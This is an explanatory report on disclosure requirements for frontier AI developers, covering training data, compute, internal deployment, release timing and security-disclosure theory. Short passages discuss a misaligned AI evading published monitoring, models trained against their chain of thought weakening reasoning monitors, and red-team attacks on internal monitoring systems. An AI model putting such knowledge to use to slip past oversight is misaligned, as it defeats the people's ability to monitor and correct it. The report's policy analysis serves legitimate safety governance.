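# Transparency Requirements for AI Development: What Disclosure Reveals, What It Exposes and What It Costs

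## What does transparency about AI development mean, and why is it disputed?

Transparency about AI development means giving people outside a developer true information about how the developer makes, tests and uses its AI systems. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. For years these companies alone decided what to publish. They still decide most of it, although laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some disclosures. Supporters of stronger requirements argue that nobody can govern, or sensibly trust, a technology whose makers keep the important facts to themselves. Critics reply that some of those facts are useful to attackers and competitors, and that producing the information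 takes time and money.

### How a frontier model is made

A model's core is its weights, a very large set of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The model learns its weights; engineers don't write them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes this learning process as a series of overlapping stages.

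Developers first collect training data, including text, images and audio from across the internet, and also license material or pay people to write it. They then remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material. These choices shape the finished model. For example, filtering can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats.

In pre-training, the next stage, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, and laws often use it to decide which models count as frontier models. How much each operation improves the model depends on the developer's algorithms, meaning the model's design and training method. Developers keep many of these methods unpublished,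 as algorithmic secrets.

Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not reliably respond in the way users want. In post-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer, or for correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems that a computer can check. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from this stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so a figure for pre-training alone is a weaker guide to a model's abilities than it once was.

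Developers alternate this training with tests. Some tests measure useful skills, while others check for dangerous ones, such as helping with cyberattacks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways around the safeguards. A developer usually summarises the results in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. The developer's safety framework, a separate published policy, describes how it plans to find and handle severe risks.

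A company may then use a model internally before any customer has access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using new models to write code, generate training data and evaluate other models. Anthropic says its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version. This stage is the hardest to see from outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public products attract scrutiny, and companies often fix the problems that come to light, but internal use doesn't expose problems in this way.

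Release is the last step, though developers continue to monitor and update the model afterward. The developer usually combines the model with filters and other software and offers it through an app or an API, a connection that lets other programs send it requests. Some developers also let anyone download the weights. Every stage produces records, from lists of data sources to incident reports, and anyone drafting a disclosure rule has to choose which of them to cover.

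### Transparency, openness and access

People often use "open" and "transparent" as synonyms. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, separates them: a model is open if its weights are publicly available, and a company is transparent if it tells the public a significant amount about its practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also defines an open model by its weights but counts documentation among the things that make a model more or less open. The narrower usage is more helpful here, so in this report transparency means disclosing facts about a model, and openness means releasing its weights, code, data or methods so that others can use or copy them.

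The two don't always go together in practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The table shows the share of questions on three topics that each of five companies answered adequately.

| Company and model | Release | How it acquired data | What the data contain | Training compute and its footprint |
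|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open weights | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | API only | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | API only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 and run it, but of the five questions about the contents of its training data, DeepSeek answered only the one about size. It did not disclose the mix of languages or subjects, or enough detail to rebuild the dataset. By contrast, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, does not let customers download Palmyra X5, but it discloses the computation, energy and water used to develop the model, as well as the cost of around $7–8 million, most of it for compute.

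Writer's example shows that a company can keep its model weights private and still be open about how it made them, but this openness might have greater downsides for a frontier developer. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most compute were also the most secretive about it.

Access, by contrast, means permission to examine a model, normally under conditions that the developer sets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: how deeply outside evaluators can look into the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities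 the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators examine the whole model and retrain it. Some evaluators get more than 20 working days, while Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Giving outsiders access to a model does not necessarily make anything public. An evaluator may spend a month examining a model under an agreement to keep the details confidential. A company may also publish a long account of its tests without letting any outsider repeat them, in which case readers have to trust the company's account.

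### Who reads a disclosure

Disclosed information has at least six kinds of reader, including the public, regulators and appointed inspectors. The public includes customers, journalists, academics and campaigners. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, observes that these people are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and takes this as a reason to favour public disclosure in many cases. Regulators use the same information to write rules and to decide where to spend a limited enforcement budget. Appointed inspectors read confidential material on everyone else's behalf and report their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for expanding this role, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential and take expertise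 to interpret.

The other three are readers a developer would rather not have. A rival company might learn of a new training run long before the product appears, or see that a competitor has moved computing power into internal research and feel pressure to do the same. A rival state has similar interests, along with military and economic strategy to consider. An attacker wants to steal the weights or get past the safeguards, and a description of the safeguards would help. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues add a seventh reader, an AI model pursuing goals its makers did not intend, which could use published details of their monitoring to evade it.

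Public disclosure reaches every audience at once. A developer that publishes a document for journalists also gives it to competitors, and it cannot take the information back. Most proposals therefore involve tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, for example, would give the public high-level summaries and send sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. Redaction, the removal of sensitive passages before publication, is a simpler version of the same idea. Its drawback is that readers of the public version cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

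Releasing the weights is the fullest form of openness, because it gives every one of these readers a permanent, working copy of the model. Others can then adapt it to a neglected language, run it without sending private data to its maker, or study it in ways an API does not permit. They can also strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do or recall the copies. Supporters of open weights concede much of this. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, accepts that users can sometimes undo a model's refusals "with trivial ease", but argues that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too thin to justify restrictions, and that keeping the best models closed would leave everyone dependent on a few firms. It would accept compulsory outside testing before release, with the findings shared with government institutes.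 So a person can favour open weights, mandatory transparency or both. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so the question concerns highly capable models.

### What developers know and governments do not

The main argument for disclosure is that developers know things outsiders don't, including what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays undisclosed, so policymakers sometimes lack evidence they need for a decision. Outsiders cannot easily work it out themselves. Almost no university can afford to rebuild a leading model to see how it behaves, and the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also have internal models more capable than anything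 they sell, so even a careful study of public products may be out of date.

The review calls the result an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Disclosure would ease the dilemma without removing it, because some of the missing knowledge does not exist. Even developers cannot always predict what a new model will do or explain why it gave a particular answer. For the same reason, Bommasani and colleagues want outside risk assessment as well as reports from developers.

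Their report also draws on the history of other industries. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled the course of global warming quite accurately, while the company told the public that such projections were uncertain. Tobacco companies also had research on the dangers of their products that the public did not see. These cases show that a company can hold good evidence of a danger for years while outsiders argue about whether the danger is real. They do not prove that AI developers are hiding anything comparable, and several developers publish unflattering test results.

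The gap also doesn't seem to be closing by itself. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall is probably due to harder questions and the addition of companies that scored poorly. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the previous year's 100 questions unchanged. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the index's better performers, published its training compute (6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations) and energy use in 2024 but disclosed neither in 2025.

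Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including protecting intellectual property and keeping the model secure. They add that withholding it can also conceal bad practice, such as training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company that withholds information is protecting legitimate interests or hiding bad practice.

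### What disclosure may cost

Bommasani and colleagues list five values that people often present as being at odds with transparency:

- privacy, since disclosures may reveal personal information;
- security, since they may reveal vulnerabilities;
- intellectual property and trade secrets, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret;
- freedom of expression, since a reporting duty may compel a company to speak;
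- innovation, since reporting may delay progress.

They regard these trade-offs as real but think companies have not yet reached the Pareto frontier, the set of positions from which nobody can gain more of one value without giving up some of another. If that is right, a good deal more disclosure is possible with little or no loss elsewhere. They also record the opposite complaint, that transparency achieves too little. Publishing facts about a harm does not compensate anyone for it, and a company may publish a great deal and change nothing, which some scholars call "transparency washing".

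Two objections to mandatory disclosure matter most for the design of any rule: it can expose weaknesses in a model, or in the company that guards it, to people who will exploit them, and it can slow progress. Developers who favour disclosure take both seriously. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls for a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards. The law would let them redact passages that could compromise public safety or the security of a model, and the paper says the rules must stay light enough not to impede innovation.

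## What would a developer have to disclose about training, and when?

The strength of these two objections depends on the fact being disclosed. A description of the data centre's defences would help a thief far more than the name of the institute that will test a model. A training run produces such facts in a rough order: plans, then test results and surprises, then a finished model with its documentation, and finally a record of how the company uses the model internally.

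### Before the run

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised to tell the public how they did so, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. In those cases they would still inform trusted bodies such as their home governments. The promise does not list the facts to share, so Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, proposes eight.

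| Planned item | What outsiders learn | What a rival or attacker could learn | Belfield's audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | When to have testers and cyber defenders ready | Likely release date | Left open |
| Training compute | Whether the run crosses a legal threshold; likely ability and emissions | Cost and likely performance | Left open |
| Training data | Whether, for example, biological sequences might give the model dangerous skills | Sources that rivals lack | Left open |
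| Expected abilities and risk level | What to prepare for | Likely performance | Left open |
| Plan for monitoring the run | Whether the company would notice a surprise | Possible security holes | Public, without exploitable detail |
| Cluster location, owner, power source and size | That no secret run is under way | Cost; which site to attack | Public where safe; otherwise governments |
| Security measures | Whether the weights are hard to steal | Gaps in the defences | Public assurance; details to governments |
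| Testers, their time and resources | Whether the testing is serious | Very little | Public |

For the first four items, Belfield describes the public benefit and the commercial cost and says only that someone must weigh them. These items are also the most useful in combination. Researchers have found that a model's performance improves predictably with the compute and data used to train it, a pattern known as scaling laws. A regulator who knows the dates, compute, dataset size and expected ability can therefore check whether they fit together. If a company forecasts a modest model but plans an enormous training run, the regulator has a reason to ask why. A competitor with the same four figures could estimate how good the company's next product will be and when it will arrive.

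Belfield argues for telling the public, and not only governments, so that schools, job centres and others can prepare. That seems a weak reason to publish exact dates, since a school could prepare about as well if it knew only the season. Government testers do need the exact date, because they have to keep staff free.

Belfield expects reporting to take little work because companies already hold all of this information. That is probably right for dates and compute, which a company needs for its own budget, but it is less clear for expected abilities. An internal forecast can be rough and wrong without consequence, whereas a company will want its lawyers to review any forecast it sends to a regulator.

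Some of this information may not stay secret anyway. Belfield points out that satellite images can show a data centre's gas turbines or its connection to a nearby power plant, and that a one-gigawatt cluster would make economic sense only for frontier training. The argument about cluster size is weaker now, because developers also run large numbers of AI agents on such hardware. Some companies already give more than a general assurance about their security. Delaney and Acharya (2025) note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that Google publicly described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level 2 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation. Level 5 means protection against the world's most capable attackers, so readers can tell that Google was not claiming to keep them out.

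Belfield's list does not include the purpose of a training run. The closest existing document is a model specification, in which a developer sets out how it wants a model to behave. *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that requiring this document would reveal very little about the leading companies' trade secrets, since they would not have to discuss their data. That makes it one of the easier items to publish. Outsiders can use it to tell whether a bad answer is a malfunction or something the developer intended.

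### During the run

During training, developers periodically save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and test them. Belfield would have companies disclose their plan for this monitoring, because scaling laws are imperfect predictors and abilities can appear unexpectedly. The test results would be more informative than the plan, because they would show when a dangerous ability emerged and whether the company reacted. But scores plotted against compute would also show rivals how efficient the developer's methods are.

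It is therefore better to give these results to a government evaluator than to publish them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, already works with companies to test models for national security risks before release, and Delaney and Acharya suggest that it could begin earlier in development. They also explain that early results are sensitive because a state that wants to reach the front of the field would have to steal internal models while they are new, and a public notice that a strong checkpoint exists would reveal when to try.

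Unexpected events include the developer's own mistakes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The incidents affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model trained this way may learn to write acceptable reasoning instead of revealing reasoning, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

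Outsiders who know this can put less trust in evidence from the model's reasoning, and other developers can check their own training code for the same fault. An attacker learns only that one kind of monitoring may be weaker. The main harm was to Anthropic's reputation, because critics took the incidents as proof of inadequate processes. A company that expects this response has a reason not to disclose its next mistake, which is an argument for requiring such reports, or at least for letting companies report confidentially.

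### After the run

Once a model is finished, its developer has to disclose more about data than about anything else. The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* lets a company list the main collections it used and describe its other sources in narrative form. A photographer might learn from this that a developer used a particular image archive, but not necessarily that it copied the photographer's own website. A rival learns the names of some large datasets without learning how much of each the developer used, what it filtered out or in what order it trained the model on the rest.

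The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already uses tiered disclosure for training methods. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for one or more of three readers: the EU's AI Office, national authorities, and the businesses that build products on the model. All three can see the model's intended uses and a general account of how the developer cleaned its data, but only the AI Office and national authorities can see the main steps of training and the reasons for key design choices. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process, which is enough to understand the general approach but far too little to copy it. Regulators get these answers only when they ask, and the code's text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, merely encourages companies to consider publishing them.

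Test results are more familiar, since companies put them in system cards, but a score is not always informative. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an analyst who studied OpenAI's published tests of whether its o1-preview model could help with biological weapons. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and wasn't sure that OpenAI could either. Delaney and colleagues would add a technical annex with the prompts, the scoring rules and the software around the model, so that others could repeat the tests. The full annex suits regulators and auditors better than the public, because future models may learn the answers once the test questions are public.

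Who should see a description of a safeguard depends on how specific the description is. Charnock and colleagues separate methods that shape a model's behaviour, such as training it to follow written principles, from safeguards that catch particular violations, such as a classifier that screens requests. Developers can usually describe the behaviour-shaping methods publicly without revealing a weakness. Details of a classifier or similar safeguard may show an attacker what it misses, so only trusted testers would see those details in full.

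### What one figure gives away

Training compute looks like a harmless number. Suppose a developer reports that a run took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and lasted 90 days. A competitor knows which chips the developer buys, and that each can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at full speed. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the competitor assumes 40% use, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip therefore contributes about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, and

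5 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>) ≈ 16,000 chips.

The 40% is a guess, but an error there changes the estimate only moderately. At 30% the estimate is about 21,000 chips, and at 50% about 13,000. Two published numbers therefore give the competitor a fair idea of the cluster's size.

The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes this method of relating chips to compute and another based on parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a short piece of text. If the same developer also disclosed that it trained on 15 trillion tokens, a reader could calculate that the model has about 560 billion parameters. For designs that use only part of their weights on each token, the calculation gives the number of parameters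 used per token. Each additional figure lets a regulator check the others, but also lets a rival work out another figure that the developer did not disclose.

Rounding can hide some of this detail. Under the EU's form, the AI Office can get compute to at least two significant figures, along with the length of the run and the number of chip-days. In this example the run took about 1.45 million chip-days, so the office could work out both the size of the cluster and the 40% utilization, which measures how well the developer's engineers run their hardware. National authorities get only the order of magnitude, 10<sup>25</sup>, and a time band, here one to three months. If 10<sup>25</sup> can mean anything up to 10<sup>26</sup>, the cluster could have between about 3,200 and 96,000 chips. A range that wide would be of little use to a competitor, but the authority can still tell that the run is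 below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in California's law.

Rounding one figure only works if the others are equally vague, and the form's energy figure is too precise. National authorities receive the energy used in training to two significant figures. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.4 kilowatts, the example run uses about 49,000 megawatt-hours, or about 1.46 million chip-days. Spread over one to three months, that implies between 16,000 and 49,000 chips, which narrows the thirtyfold range to threefold. This may do no harm, because the authorities have a duty of confidentiality, but a company that published the same numbers would reveal much more than it intended.

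Delaying public disclosure also protects the developer. If the regulator gets the exact figures at once and the public gets them a year later, competitors can still calculate the size of the cluster, but the cluster will be old. With the cost of the largest runs more than tripling each year, a developer that kept pace would already be planning something much bigger. The regulator loses nothing under this arrangement, but the public loses the advance warning that Belfield wanted to give it.

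### Models at work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. Earlier definitions covered only models that never leave the company, so they would exclude a public model with access to the training system. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

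A developer would disclose its internal models' capabilities by reporting how those models relate to its public ones, where their abilities differ, how the internal models score on a few tests of AI research skill, and what share of internal computing goes to running them. If an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one, outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had. The developer would tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, to avoid alerting rivals to a new training run. It could publish a normalised or high-level figure for compute, or report compute in confidence if publishing even that figure would encourage a race.

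Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies could also protect figures such as the share of compute by reporting them confidentially to a government, perhaps as industry-wide aggregates. But because there are so few frontier developers, an aggregate protects less than it appears to. Each company can subtract its own figure from the total, and with only two or three others included, the remainder is not very anonymous.

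Usage covers the tasks that models perform, how long they work without human direction (seconds, minutes, hours or days) and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. These facts indicate how far an error could spread before anyone noticed. Human review has become a more pressing question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Disclosing usage could show a rival where in the development process AI is proving useful, including uses the rival had not thought of. Charnock and colleagues would therefore publish only broad descriptions, such as "coding assistance", and give the details to trusted third parties. They admit that this would not protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator disliked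 what it read.

Some of this information is already public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* includes previously unreported internal data, and Bodkin and colleagues cite later Anthropic measurements in which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. An AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. OpenAI has published similar figures. Neither company has said what value would make it slow down, and none of the numbers measures whether staff understand the work they approve.

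Experts can disagree widely about what a precise figure implies. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the fourfold one its staff reported with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that speeding up staff about fivefold would be enough, in which case the reported gain could be quite close to doubling the pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asks in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* for larger staff surveys with more detailed response options. Publishing the survey questions and sample size would place almost no burden on Anthropic and would make the figure easier to interpret.

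The safety mitigations category covers monitoring, human approval, and attempts to defeat both. Outside scrutiny has already been useful here, as when METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Developers would share the details only with trusted parties, as with other safeguards.

Governance disclosures cover who can use the internal models, what uses the company forbids, and what happens after an incident. Publishing this information mostly risks the company's reputation, but it can affect safety too. A company that must publish what it finds may look less hard for problems, or may point to a competitor's weaker rules to justify its own. Charnock and colleagues propose that reviewers keep their findings confidential, which should make companies more candid but also removes some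 of the public pressure to improve. Delaney and colleagues warn that details of staff vetting, access controls and monitoring would help an employee who wanted to steal or sabotage a model, so they recommend putting those details in a separate annex that only regulators see.

For companies that find the whole list too much, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four disclosures:

- the worrying behaviours they monitor for, and their planned responses;
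- broadly, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models;
- the safety mitigations in place;
- the proportion of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews, and how.

They argue that these offer large benefits at little cost. But they did not study the cost in staff and time, so their claim about cost rests on how much of the material companies already produce.

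### When the report is due

Most of this information could go in a system card on the day of release. Companies already write these documents, and a release is easy for a regulator to notice. But by then the company may have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent high-profile incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic involved models that had not been released to the public, so a rule that applies only from release would not have covered them.

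Greenblatt's August 2025 post, *Attaching requirements to model releases has…*, sets out the case against tying disclosure to release. Companies are usually in a great hurry to launch. If they have to finish a safety report first, managers will press staff to write it quickly, which will make the report worse and use safety researchers' time inefficiently. Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use, including the risk of theft. A rule that applies at release may encourage everyone to think of release as the dangerous moment, and it doesn't naturally cover models that the company never releases.

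Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every quarter, or within a month or so of a release. They would also have to report on an internal model if it was clearly more capable than their public ones and had been in use for some time, but they could wait a few months before publishing to avoid revealing a coming product. Greenblatt does not want to require reports before internal use, since this would make the rush worse and companies would strongly resist revealing unreleased models. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR takes a stricter view of testing, if not of publication, saying that companies should at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

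Greenblatt acknowledges a weakness of quarterly reports, which is that a model can do harm before the report on it is due. Outsiders would, in effect, be judging the current model by evidence about the previous one. Greenblatt considers this acceptable if progress is slow and continuous, and if safety measures are strong enough for the models that a company might train in the next six months or so. These conditions look harder to meet now. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in 2026 that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" because AI was helping to build it. Greenblatt's reasoning implies that companies should report more often when progress is faster.

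One reply to the post added that risk assessments before release might discourage companies from releasing models. More progress would then happen in secret, perhaps including a very rapid phase in which AI systems improve one another. Another reply proposed auditing the organisation as well as each model. An auditor would check whether the company has sensible policies on when to test and what to disclose, and whether it follows them. This avoids having to choose a moment in the life of each model. The commenter conceded that the management audit Anthropic had passed did not cover what matters most.

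Delaney and colleagues tie the report to a change in risk. They want each developer to maintain a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its internal use is acceptably safe. If a new model or an incident undermines that argument, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update. A quarterly report covers small changes that add up. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest reporting after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This kind of trigger is weak because the developer decides when it has occurred. If changes are frequent, the rush that Greenblatt describes could also return.

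Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of rule matters. Anthropic was using an early version internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. It gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release, so a rule triggered by general release might never have applied. A quarterly report could have arrived before or after the announcement, depending on when it was due. Under the 14-day rule, a regulator would have had a report by about 10 March.

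Competitors reading that report would also have learned of a major advance in cyber abilities four weeks before Anthropic announced it. The earlier a report is due, the stronger the case for sending it to a regulator in confidence and publishing a summary later.

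## When does publishing information help attackers more than defenders?

Cryptographers faced this question long before AI developers did. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. He assumed that an enemy would eventually capture the equipment or the manual, and he wanted messages to stay secret even then. Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a system should stay secure when an enemy knows everything about it except the key, a piece of information, such as a password, that users choose and can change. An army that loses a key can pick a new one the same day, but replacing the whole system might take years. The mathematician Claude Shannon later told designers, more bluntly, to assume that "the enemy knows the system being used".

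### The case against obscurity

Security by obscurity means protecting a system mainly by keeping secret how it works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, trace how security researchers came to distrust it. They concede that hiding a design can help, since an attacker must first work out what the system does. But they object to depending on secrecy, because a hidden flaw can still be found, and an owner who expects nobody to look has less reason to fix it.

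Publishing a design also brings in people who will test it. NIST, the US standards agency, runs public competitions for new encryption methods. Every entrant must publish a full description of its method, and researchers around the world try to break the method. Companies then use the methods that survive, even in products whose other parts they keep secret. Programmers say that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but Hall and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that this works only if people actually study the code and developers fix the bugs that are found.

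A case study of anonymised data shows disclosure both helping and hurting. Companies once published supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers then showed that they could identify people in them. Experts had questioned anonymisation for years, but companies changed their practices only after researchers demonstrated working attacks. The same research led to differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a dataset reveals about any one person. Publishing the attacks did a lot of good, but nobody could undo the harm from publishing the data, because other people already had copies.

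### What Hall and colleagues carry over to AI

One of the three lessons Hall and colleagues draw for AI concerns threat models, which specify the attacks a system should resist, under what conditions, and which attacks it does not cover. They find that AI researchers say more about what their methods guarantee than about what those methods don't guarantee. They would like readers who think of a new threat to be able to look up whether the developer claims to handle it.

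They also want developers to welcome outside attacks on their systems and have a clear process for handling the results. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage this work, much as software companies once threatened people who reported bugs. Finally, they argue that people who can neither understand nor avoid a technology need institutions such as certifiers and regulators to check it for them, and that those institutions depend on disclosure.

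Hall and colleagues describe where the comparison with software security weakens. A software company can publish its program without exposing its customers' data, but an AI model's behaviour comes from its training data, which may be private, and the code explains little without it. It is also less clear whom to warn about a flaw. If a model repeats text that it memorised, a researcher might tell the developer, the owner of the text or the people it describes, whose interests may conflict. Publishing the measures a developer optimises for can also make them easier to game, a problem that Hall and colleagues think has no good parallel in security. They mention a suggestion that biosecurity is a better comparison, because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix.

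These concessions weaken the case for publishing exactly how a safeguard works, but they hardly affect the case for stating in general terms what it does not cover or for letting outsiders test it. The argument also relies on analogy, and Hall and colleagues did not measure whether disclosure makes AI systems safer.

### Swire's model

Security programmers say "there is no security through obscurity," while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships." Peter Swire, an American law professor, set out to explain how both could be right.

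Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but it won't catch that person again or anyone they have warned. Secrecy therefore protects best against a first attack. Attackers can easily test a firewall or a mass-market program many times and share what they learn, so its secrets don't last. A hidden camera can stay secret because a trespasser can walk past it many times without learning that it is there.

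This distinction applies to AI safeguards too. A chatbot's refusal is like the pit, since a user sees it at once and can rephrase the request. A monitor that silently flags suspicious accounts for later review is more like the camera. Secrecy should protect the monitor for longer, so a developer has a better reason to withhold the details of its monitoring than to withhold the list of subjects its model refuses to discuss.

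Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The examples here illustrate each case.

| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: code that many programmers can check and improve | Public domain: a street map that everyone already has |
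| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: a warning to banks about a new kind of fraud | Military: the location of a minefield |

The military case depends partly on organisation. An army knows who its soldiers are, so it can inform them alone and order them to change their defences. The maker of a popular program has millions of users it has never met and cannot command, so it may have to tell everyone in order to reach the people who need to know. A frontier developer falls somewhere between the two. It can privately brief a regulator or a few large customers, but not everyone who has downloaded its weights. States' fear of foreign inspection also applies mostly to the military case.

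Swire's 2001 draft adds a warning about motives. Companies with monopoly power, and government agencies, tend to hide more than is best for society.

### When the knowledge itself is dangerous

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full weights of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used arguments from the same field to call for immediate release. Two master's students built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was pointless.

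Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that both sides of the disclosure debate relied too heavily on the analogy with computer security. Among the factors they list as determining whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more are whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. A scientific insight helps fairly expert attackers, code helps less expert ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

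Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should decide whether to publish by asking what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because every research group could use it.

How much publishing helps defenders depends on whether they already knew of the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how hard it is to spread. It helps a lot in software, where a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and computers install it automatically. It helps much less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems. Publishing designs for a uranium centrifuge is even less useful to defenders, since the designs help someone make a bomb but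 do not help anyone build a better shelter.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help defenders less in AI than in software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Detectors may help, but attackers can use them too. When the developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, removed every article their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

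That conclusion applies mainly to openness and much less to transparency. An attacker can do little with the news that a developer missed its own deadline for a safety test. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the other benefits of publication, including accountability, so a disclosure that slightly harms security could still be worthwhile.

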